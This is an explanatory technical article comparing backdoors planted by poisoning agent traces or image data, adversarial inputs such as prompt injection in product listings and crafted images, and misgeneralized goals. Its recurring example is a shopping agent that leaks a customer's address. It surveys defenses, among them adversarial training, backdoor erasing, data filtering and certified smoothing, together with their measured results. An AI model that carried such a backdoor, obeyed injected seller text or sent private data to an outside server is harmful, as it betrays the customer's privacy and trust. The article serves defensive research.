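# Which defenses carry over between planted backdoors and adversarial inputs at deployment

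## What are a backdoor, an adversarial input and a misgeneralized goal?

An AI model that passes its tests can still do harm in use because of a backdoor, an adversarial input or a misgeneralized goal. A *backdoor* is behavior that someone deliberately planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, which is a particular pattern, phrase or condition. An *adversarial input* is an image or text that someone crafted to make an untampered model err. A *misgeneralized goal* is one that nobody planted. The model learned to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal throughout training but differs from it in later situations.

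Most defenses target only one of these failures. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, surveyed work on backdoors and adversarial images and found it so divided by type of attack that a system's overall robustness is hard to examine. AI alignment researchers study misgeneralized goals in a separate literature. Researchers therefore have to test each defense to learn whether its protection carries over from one failure to another, and the answer depends largely on how each failure works.

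### An agent and a leaked address

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During *training*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs on example data score better. After *deployment*, the weights usually stay fixed while the model turns new inputs into outputs.

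An *agent* is a model whose outputs become actions. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a web agent's work into four steps. Software first collects a screenshot and a list of the buttons, links and fields on the page. The model reads these and the user's request, then writes what to do next. A second piece of software extracts a command from that text, such as a click on element 21, and the browser carries it out. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that maps an observation $o$ to an action $a$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights.

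Suppose a customer asks such an agent to buy a kettle. To complete the order, the agent has to pass the customer's home address to the seller's server. Instead it sends the home address to an outside server that has no part in the sale. The log shows one outgoing request with private data in it, and it would look the same under any of these histories:

- (a) An attacker slipped altered examples into the training data, and these tied the act of sending the address to a hidden element on the page. The kettle page contains that element.
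- (b) The training was clean, but the page or the product image carries a crafted instruction to send the address.
- (c) Nobody attacked anything. In training, the web address shown on the page was always the seller's, so the agent learned to send customer data to whatever web address it sees.

### Backdoors: the fault is in the weights, waiting for a trigger

Developers rarely train an agent from nothing. They take an existing model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on recordings of an agent at work. Each recording, or *trace*, is a sequence of observations paired with actions:

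$$\tau = \{(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\}$$

In case (a), the attacker takes some normal traces and changes one step in each. The attacker adds a hidden element to the page, for example an accessibility label that a browser does not display but that the agent's software reads. Then the attacker replaces the recorded action with one that posts the customer's data to the attacker's server. This tampering is *poisoning*. Training pushes the model to reproduce the normal traces and the altered ones alike, so it learns to shop and also learns the link between the element and the leak. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the result as a policy with two modes:

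$$\pi_{\theta'}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\[2pt] \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the attack, $t$ is the trigger, $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious behavior and $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal one. The formula describes the attacker's goal, which is for the model to behave maliciously with high probability when the trigger is present and normally when it is absent. A reviewer who opened the model's files would find the same kind of numbers as in any other network, with no "if" statement that checks for the trigger.

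An attacker can also plant a backdoor without supplying the traces directly. Boisvert and colleagues consider a developer who downloads and fine-tunes a published base model, unaware that its weights already contain a backdoor. In their third scenario, the attacker tampers with the websites where a stronger "teacher" agent collects traces, without touching the developer's files. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) adds other entry points, including the software libraries that developers train with and outside companies hired to train models. Some attackers edit the stored weights instead of tampering with the data.

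A trigger can look ordinary. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes "semantic" triggers, where the attacker gives a chosen label to every training image with some natural feature, such as a green car or racing stripes. Any green car then sets off the backdoor, so nobody has to alter an input at deployment. For the shopping agent, the trigger could be a kettle in a certain color. With an artificial trigger, the attacker must also get the pattern into the model's input, which is why NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both training data and test inputs.

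A defender can learn very little about a backdoor beforehand from ordinary testing. Gao and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out examples cannot reveal one. Under the formula, an agent tested only on pages without $t$ follows $\pi^{\star}$ on all of them. The defender has to find evidence in the traces or the weights, or make a lucky guess at the trigger. How much of this evidence a defender can get depends on what they obtained from outside. Li and colleagues compare three situations. A developer who adopted someone else's dataset can inspect every example. One who had an outside platform do the training receives the finished model but had no control over the training. One who only rents access to a third party's model can process its inputs and outputs but cannot modify the model.

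### Adversarial inputs: the worst case within a permitted set

In case (b) the attacker alters something that the deployed agent will read, and nobody has touched the weights. For example, a dishonest seller can add a sentence to the product description or photo telling shopping assistants to confirm the customer's address with an outside server. If the agent obeys the sentence as though it came from the customer, that is *prompt injection*. The seller can also shift the photo's colors by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photo contains no legible instruction, but it changes what the model computes. Han and colleagues distinguish the two attacks because injection relies on the agent following planted text, while an altered image changes how the agent perceives the page. Both count here as adversarial inputs.

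The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the *loss*, a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ gets further from the right answer $y$ on input $x$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ and looks for the worst one allowed:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

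The set of permitted changes, $\mathcal{S}$, specifies how much power the attacker has. For images, researchers often let each color value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. For example, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ means that no value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can compute the model's gradients (the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest) takes a step in that direction, brings the total change back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside, and repeats.

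Mądry and colleagues then place this attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization is *adversarial training*, which searches for weights that keep the average loss over the data low even when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input. A low average loss under these changes provides a guarantee only about changes inside $\mathcal{S}$.

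The same idea covers shopping agents and text. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, replace the loss with the probability that an agent picks the attacker's product. They maximize it twice, over images within a pixel budget and over product descriptions that stay grammatical and close in meaning to the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} P[f_\theta(I_0+\delta)=t] \qquad\qquad \max_{T\in\mathcal{N}(T_0)} P[f_\theta(I_0,T)=t]$$

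In these two expressions, $t$ is the attacker's product, not a trigger. $I_0$ and $T_0$ are the original image and description, $f_\theta$ is the agent's choice, and $\mathcal{N}(T_0)$ is the set of permitted rewordings. For the leaked address, "sends the data to the attacker's server" replaces "picks the attacker's product". Prompt injection fits the formula less well because its permitted set is anything the website lets a seller write, which no small $\varepsilon$ can bound. This makes it much harder to state a guarantee like the ones for pixels.

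Attackers also differ in what they know. Jiang and colleagues assume a seller who can edit only their own listing and cannot see the model's internals. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who studies the agent's code and its openly available model in advance. During the attack, this attacker controls only one image on the page, such as a product thumbnail, and cannot change the website's code, the agent or the customer's request. The image has to work wherever the page places it.

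Before deployment, a defender has no particular attack to find. The crafted page may not exist yet, and it leaves no trace in the training data or the weights. The defender can attack their own model and measure how high the loss goes, but this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a better attacker may find an input that raises it further.

### Misgeneralized goals: nobody did anything wrong

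Case (c) can arise without an attacker or a mistake in the scoring. Suppose the developers trained the agent on one marketplace, where the only web address on the checkout page was always the seller's. They intended the agent to learn the rule "send the customer's details to the seller". A simpler rule, "send the customer's details to the web address on the page", produces the same actions and earns the same score on every training page. If the agent learned the simpler rule and after deployment meets a checkout page that shows an advertiser's web address, it competently sends the customer's home address there.

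Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal definition. Developers train an agent to maximize a reward $R$, the *intended objective*. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little of that reward, because it appears to optimize a different reward $R' \neq R$, the *behavioral objective*. They name two preconditions: the training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in the new one, and there must be a proxy $R'$ that correlates with $R$ in training but diverges from it later. For example, a video-game agent that always found its coin at the right-hand end of a level keeps running right after the coin has moved. Even when both conditions hold, which goal the model learns depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to favor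 some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn in many cases. The shopping agent's proxy is easier because it requires no notion of who the seller is.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition beyond reward-based training. In their account, two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

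Their definition excludes two similar failures. The first is a loss of competence, as when an agent gets stuck on an unfamiliar checkout page. The second is *specification gaming*, where the reward itself is wrong. The agent would be doing this if the developers had rewarded *any* completed form, regardless of who received it. By "goal", Shah and colleagues mean only that the behavior is consistent with pursuing something. They do not assume that the model represents the goal internally or wants it.

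This is hard for a defender to look for, because every trace is correct and the developers would approve of every recorded action. The only clue is that no training page ever showed a web address other than the seller's. A defender has to think of the distinction between the seller's address and other addresses before they can notice that the data never tested it.

### How the failures compare

| | Backdoor | Adversarial input | Misgeneralized goal |
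|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | An attacker who can reach the training data, the training process or the weights | An attacker who can reach something the model reads | Nobody; the training data left the goal ambiguous |
| When it arises | Usually before deployment | At deployment | During training |
| Where the fault lies | In the weights; the input switches it on | In the input, which exploits a weakness of clean weights | In the weights; the input is innocent |
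| What a defender could observe beforehand | Altered traces or odd weights, given access to them; test scores look normal | General weakness under trial attacks; no sign of the actual attack | No bad example; at most a missing kind of example |

The distinction between attacking the weights and attacking the input is less clear than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues discuss *universal adversarial patches*, single patterns that fool an untampered model on many different inputs, and call them a kind of "ghost" backdoor. The difference is that a backdoor's author can pick any trigger, while a patch's maker has to compute a pattern that happens to work on the model. According to Li and colleagues, the mechanisms also differ, with backdoors exploiting a network's excess capacity to learn and adversarial images exploiting the gap between how models and people perceive.

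Backdoors and adversarial inputs also differ in timing. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, records when an attacker inserts something separately from when it takes effect, and puts prompt injection and backdoors in different classes. A prompt injection can still become a backdoor trigger if a teacher agent obeys it while collecting traces and a developer then trains a second agent on those traces. Boisvert and colleagues distinguish the two by persistence, since the second agent carries the behavior in its weights.

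A misgeneralized goal can fit the backdoor formula. Let $t$ stand for "the page shows a web address other than the seller's". The shopping agent leaks data when $t$ is present and behaves well otherwise. But nobody chose this $t$, and the agent has no second mode because it follows a single rule throughout. A method that searches for a planted association may therefore find nothing. An attacker who discovers the rule can still collect the data by putting their own web address on a page, without planting a trigger or writing a hidden instruction.

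### Five families of defense

*Hardening by training* changes the weights before deployment, typically by adversarial training, so that the model itself withstands attack. In a *training audit*, also done before deployment, someone checks the data, the training process or the finished weights for signs of tampering. *Input sanitization* alters, marks or rejects an input at run time, before the model acts on it.

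An *action filter* comes later still, after the model chooses an action but before the action is carried out. It might let the shopping agent send data only to approved servers, or only after the customer approves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *interpretability* as the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings. Developers can use interpretability methods to read the network's internal activity, either on the finished model or while the model runs.

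### How to measure whether a defense works

The basic measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behavior. Studies define success differently. For image classifiers, Li and colleagues count triggered images that receive the attacker's label. For agents, Boisvert and colleagues count a success only when the agent performs the malicious action with the attacker's web address. The stricter standard matters because a model can write a harmful command that the surrounding software then fails to execute. An attack success rate also means little without a measure of ordinary usefulness, such as the share of tasks the agent completes, because a shopping agent can avoid leaking an address by refusing every order.

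A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Judging a detector requires both rates, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 product pages carry an attack, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 9 of the 10 attacks and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

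Both figures can flatter a defense if the attacker did not know about it. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs the attack around the defense. If a function $g$ cleans each input before the model reads it, the adaptive attacker no longer maximizes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ but

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,g(x+\delta),\,y)$$

and so searches for changes that survive the cleaning. Backdoor attackers adapt as well. Many defenses assumed that every poisoned example contains the same trigger, and Li and colleagues describe attacks that vary the trigger from one example to the next. They warn that defenses resting on observation alone can fall to such attacks, while defenses with a mathematical guarantee usually perform worse in practice because their assumptions seldom hold. The two kinds of attacker do not adapt on the same schedule, however. Someone who plants a backdoor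 must largely commit before deployment, whereas someone who writes prompt injections can revise the text after every failure.

A misgeneralized goal involves no attacker, so nobody adapts to the defense and there is no attack success rate to measure. The closest equivalent is the share of unfamiliar situations in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal, and that share depends heavily on which situations the tester thought to include.

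## Does making an image model robust to adversarial images protect it from backdoors?

Making an image model robust to adversarial images sometimes protects it from backdoors, depending mainly on the trigger. Training a model to withstand adversarial images can suppress a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, but it usually leaves a backdoor with a small, bold patch intact, and in some experiments it made the backdoor stronger. Image classifiers are well suited to testing whether defenses carry over, because an experimenter can plant a backdoor, harden the model against adversarial images and count how often each attack still works.

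Most of these experiments use a few standard sets of labeled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The *target class* is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered pictures.

### What a trigger shares with a universal adversarial pattern

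The universal patches mentioned earlier are a kind of *universal adversarial perturbation*, a fixed change that works on almost any image. At deployment, such a pattern looks like a backdoor trigger because in both cases someone adds the same marks to any picture and the model returns the attacker's label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) observes that both attacks add a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class.

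The two attackers solve different problems, though. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the label that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to image $x$, and let $y^*$ be the target class. The maker of a universal pattern solves for a change $\delta$ with the weights fixed:

$$\text{given } \theta,\ \text{find } \delta \text{ such that } f_{\theta}(x+\delta)=y^* \text{ for most } x$$

The author of a backdoor fixes the trigger $t$ and solves for the weights:

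$$\text{given } t,\ \text{find } \theta' \text{ such that } f_{\theta'}(x+t)=y^* \text{ and } f_{\theta'}(x)=f_{\theta}(x) \text{ for most } x$$

A backdoor trigger can be much smaller than a universal adversarial pattern because the model's weights adapt to the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model that a single pixel activates. They also built one that switches a model from counting the faces in a photo to recognizing particular people.

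Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that a model with proven robustness to adversarial images is also robust to backdoors that work like universal perturbations. They do not expect it to be protected against semantic triggers, such as a green car, or against physical objects in the scene used as triggers.

### Attacking a backdoored model tends to find the backdoor

Ordinary adversarial attacks on a backdoored model often produce the backdoor's target label. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, planted backdoors in classifiers and then ran *untargeted* attacks on them, which count any wrong label as a success. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, the wrong labels were spread about evenly over the nine other classes, at about 11% each, but on a backdoored model more than 40% of the adversarial images were classified as the backdoor's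 target class. The pattern held for several kinds of trigger and on several datasets.

Mu and colleagues suspect that planting a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, and that an attack which follows the gradient runs into it. For a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a neural network, they proved a version of this. Let $r$ be the adversarial change, $P$ the trigger, $r_\perp$ the part of $r$ that points in the direction of $P$, $\ell$ the number of poisoned examples, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the model separates clean examples. Then

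$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\big(\ell|P|^2+\sqrt2K/(e^{\tau}+K)\big)^2}}$$

With many poisoned examples or a strong trigger, $\ell|P|^2$ dominates and the right-hand side approaches 0.38. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a random change typically has a share of about 0.02 in any given direction. So the attack on the linear model partly rebuilds the trigger without being given it.

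A defender can use this to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Mu and colleagues' method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, works as follows:

1. Attack the backdoored model to get adversarial versions of a set of images.
2. Fine-tune the model on these versions with their correct labels. Inside the network they resemble triggered images, so the model in effect sees the trigger paired with every class and unlearns the link to one.
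3. Fine-tune on the unaltered images to recover accuracy.
4. If no trustworthy images are available, begin with a random sample of the suspect training data. After each round, keep the training images on which the original and repaired models agree most, and repeat.

With a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, the method cut the success rates of five CIFAR-10 backdoors from about 99% or more to at most 1.4%, while accuracy stayed at 93% or above. The clean data alone accounted for some of that drop, since plain fine-tuning on the same images left success rates between 4% and 13%. The adversarial step mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, where plain fine-tuning left a patch backdoor at 99.3% and the full method cut it to 1.7%. Without clean images, the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor still worked 11.3% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate what a defender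 could achieve, because Mu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the adversarial changes to each backdoor, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do that.

As the backdoor fades, step 2 turns into ordinary adversarial training. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation to develop a successor method. The new method averages the weights of successive repaired models, adds a second filter for poisoned images, and uses the images it flags to train the backdoor out. On a CIFAR-10 model with a whole-image trigger, backdoor success fell from 100% to 0.55%, while accuracy on adversarial images rose from 0.24% to 59%. In a separate comparison, the method reached 76.1% accuracy on adversarial images, and standard adversarial training reached 77.5%.

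So adversarial images can repair a backdoored model and make it more robust at the same time. But most of the adversarial images used in this repair have correct labels. A developer who trains a model from scratch on poisoned data lacks this advantage, because the poisoned images keep the attacker's labels throughout training.

### Adversarial training, step by step

The min-max formula given earlier describes a loop:

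1. Take a batch of labeled training images.
2. *Inner maximization.* Run the gradient attack described earlier on each image. A typical setting is $\varepsilon=8/255$, with ten steps of $2/255$.
3. *Outer minimization.* Compute the loss on the altered images, using the labels in the dataset, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Go on to the next batch, usually for about a hundred passes over the data.

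Ten attack steps mean ten extra gradient computations for each update of the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

Suppose an image in the batch contains a trigger. Step 2 searches for changes that make the model miss the label in the dataset, which is the attacker's target class, and damaging the trigger is an efficient way to do that. If the permitted changes can damage the trigger badly enough, the model cannot rely on it in step 3. Otherwise, the trigger survives every round while subtler cues get scrambled, and it becomes the most dependable sign of the target class. For example, a black-and-white checkerboard survives a limit of 8/255, because changes that small can turn a black pixel very dark gray but not white.

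### When adversarial training made the backdoor stronger

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same poisoned data, one normally and the other adversarially. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, measuring 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. This was a *clean-label* attack, meaning that all the poisoned images already belonged to the target class and kept their correct labels. Such an attack is harder to notice than one with false labels, but weaker, because the model can learn the class from the rest of the picture.

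| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, adversarial images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, a backdoor attack that almost always failed against the normally trained network succeeded about two-thirds of the time against the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training also made attacks with little poisoned data or a tiny trigger more successful. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the success rate rose from 15.2% under normal training to 88.9% under adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

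Weng and colleagues explain this through *robust features*. A photograph contains many fine patterns that predict its class well but that a tiny change can destroy, and a normally trained network uses them. Adversarial training penalizes this, so the network comes to rely on features that survive small changes, such as overall shapes. A bold sticker also survives small changes, and the attacker has ensured that it always appears with the target class. As evidence, Weng and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced each network's output. The adversarially trained network's maps more closely matched what a person would see in the picture.

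One of their results fits this account less well. They tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they describe as non-robust, but adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Robustness here probably has to mean robustness to the changes used in training. Removing all the blue can shift a color value by as much as 255 steps, and the attack used during training could undo only 8 of them.

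The same paper tested two ways of cleaning the data before training. Both train a helper network on the suspect data and look for images that produce unusual activity inside it. One method removes outliers, and the other splits each class into two clusters and removes the suspicious one. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 81.6% of the images removed by the outlier method were actually poisoned when the poison was falsely labeled and training was normal, compared with 50.1% when the poison was clean-label and training was adversarial. For clustering, the figures were 100% and 48.2%. Neither method did much to protect the adversarially trained network. Clean-label poison is harder to spot in any case, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference adversarial training caused.

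Repairing the model after training worked better. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and fine-tunes the model to ignore it. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% on the adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on the normally trained one. The two networks again differed in the type of poison as well as the training. Weng and colleagues suggested combining adversarial training with such a repair as a quick way to get robustness to both adversarial images and backdoors.

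### The kind of perturbation matters

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. (This Gao is not the lead author of the 2020 survey.) They kept the training loop but varied the permitted changes. They trained some models against limited changes to pixel values, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments. They trained others against *spatial* changes, which move pixels slightly instead of recoloring them, or against changes limited by a measure of how different two pictures look to a person.

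For a clean-label checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, the effect of adversarial training depended on the per-pixel limit. As the limit rose to 12/255, backdoor success climbed to 100%, much as Weng and colleagues had found. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy on ordinary images was only about 70%. Spatial training worked far better, cutting backdoor success from 100% to 3.03% while keeping accuracy at 84.2%, compared with 94.8% for an undefended model. Gao and colleagues conjecture that moving the pixels distorts the checkerboard so much that the model can't use it as a cue.

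The result was the opposite for the *Blended* attack, which overlays a faint cartoon cat on the whole image. Adversarial training with a per-pixel limit of only 4/255 cut the attack's success from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Training on random spatial distortions was a poor substitute for training on adversarial ones. At about the same accuracy, it left the patch backdoor working 45% of the time.

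A defender does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues trained models on adversarial images that combined pixel changes of up to 2/255 with small spatial changes. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no backdoor succeeded more than 6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one whole-image backdoor still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

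*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a drawback. It analyzes a simplified model in which adversarial training penalizes steep changes in the output as the input changes. This penalty provably weakens the poison, but a function too smooth to react to a trigger also reacts less to genuine detail.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimizes the poisoned images against adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 48.7% against normal training. They suspect that the attacker's optimization problem was too hard for their method, so a better method might succeed. They tested only per-pixel training, so the result may not hold for composite training.

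### How far the two papers conflict

Weng et al. and Gao et al. both found that adversarial training strengthens a clean-label patch backdoor at per-pixel limits up to 12/255, but they disagree about how far the finding extends. Weng et al. reported the same trend in every setting they tried, while Gao et al. call the finding incomplete because it breaks down for larger limits and other kinds of image changes. Spatial adversarial training is a stronger counterexample than the larger limits, since few developers would accept the 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 that comes with those limits.

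The two studies' results for overlays are harder to reconcile. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the success rate of a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 90.9%, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by a cartoon cat. The studies used different overlays, and they also labeled the altered images differently. The watermarked images kept their correct labels, while the images with the cat were given false ones.

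False labels could well help the defender. If the training loop can erase the trigger from a frog labeled "ship", the model is left with an ordinary frog and a wrong label, which it cannot learn without getting other frogs wrong. An experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) fits this account, although it probably repeats work from 2021 and so adds little that is new. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked every time after normal training and never after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's error on its own training data rose from 2% to 7%, about what you would expect if it had not learned the poisoned 5%. False labels do not help the defender when the loop cannot erase the trigger, as later experiments with patches confirmed.

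### Filtering the data before adversarial training

Those experiments came from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) builds a defense on the same split between bold and faint triggers. *Anti-backdoor learning* means training a clean model on data that may contain poison, usually by separating the poisoned examples from the rest. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a rough separation is enough if adversarial training follows.

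Their method first trains a temporary model on all the data, then attacks every training image in five steps with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. The attack changes the model's label for most ordinary images, but not for images with a bold patch, because the model links the patch so firmly to the target class. The method discards the images whose labels don't change and adversarially trains a new model on the rest. It thus finds bold triggers through the same strong link to the target class that made them dangerous in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

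The results on CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned, show what each part contributes. The figures are backdoor success rates:

| Trigger | Adversarial training alone | Filter, then normal training | Filter, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch (BadNets) | 100% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Stripes adapted to each image (IAB) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Faint cartoon overlay (Blend) | 3.4% | 99.95% | 2.6% |
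| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 3.6% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

The filter removed almost all the checkerboard images but almost none of the overlaid ones. Adversarial training largely worked against the overlaid images but not the checkerboard ones. Neither part stopped the stripes alone. The filter reduced the poisoned share from 10% to 0.3%, which was still enough to plant the backdoor under normal training. Adversarial training failed against the full 10% but could suppress the remaining 0.3%.

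Across seven backdoors, the average attack success rate was 59.2% with adversarial training alone and 3.0% with the filter added. Adding the filter lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 83.4% to 82.9% and slightly raised accuracy on adversarial images, to 47.2%. Four defenses aimed only at backdoors kept more accuracy, between 88% and 91% on average, but against each of them at least one backdoor succeeded more than half the time. The combined method was less effective under heavier poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the warping backdoor succeeded 14.3% of the time and accuracy fell to 72.2%. This attack also adds decoy images, so it had altered 60% of the training set.

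An attacker who knew of this defense would want a trigger faint enough to pass the filter but able to survive adversarial training. Grond, the backdoor in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), may come close. Adversarial training did not lower its success rate on CIFAR-10 models with three different architectures, though it made the models much more robust to adversarial images. This is surprising given the reasoning so far, because Grond's trigger is itself a type of adversarial perturbation. The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail against a faint trigger, but it did not include the KIT filter, which might still remove the poisoned images.

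### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Experiments can only cover the triggers that someone thought to try, but a *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output. The best-known way to get one for large networks is *randomized smoothing*. The defender adds separate random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the model and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

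*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the exact limit. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the alteration has an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that color values run from 0 to 1, that $\sigma=0.5$, and that the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$,

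$$R\approx\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$$

A 3-by-3 patch covers nine pixels with three color values each. If all 27 values change from one extreme to the other, the norm of the change is $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$, about eight times the certified radius. Changing even a single pixel completely exceeds the radius, with a norm of $\sqrt3\approx1.7$. To certify the patch with the same noise, the model would have to give the winning label to all but about one in $10^{25}$ noisy copies. If the probabilities stayed the same, $\sigma$ would have to be about 4, four times the whole range of a color value, and that much noise would hide the picture.

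The formula is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved without further assumptions about the underlying model. This helps explain another result from Weng and colleagues, who tested a different kind of certified training on MNIST. The certified network was robust to small changes, but backdoor success rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. The sticker they used lay outside the changes that the certificate covered.

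Another gap in a certificate for the input is that it shows the output stays constant near a given image, but not that the output is right. If a large trigger pushes a picture well into the target class, the model may give every noisy copy the attacker's label, and the defender gets a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Poisoning may also have changed what the model predicts for a picture with no trigger.

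*RAB* (2020) smooths over the training data as well as the input. The defender makes many noisy versions of the whole training set, trains a model on each, and lets these models vote on noisy copies of the test image. The certificate guarantees that if the total tampering with the training data and the test image is small enough, the vote comes out the same as it would have without any tampering. The defender has to train many models, and their accuracy on clean images typically drops because they learned from noisy data.

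The radius formula shows how demanding such a guarantee is. It can be applied to all the training images and the test image as one long list of numbers, with the same noise on all of them and the labels left alone. If the attacker adds a trigger of norm $d$ to $r$ training images and to the test image, the total change has norm $d\sqrt{r+1}$. With a radius of 0.64 and 100 poisoned images, the certificate covers only triggers with $d$ below about 0.064, compared with 0.64 if only the test image were changed.

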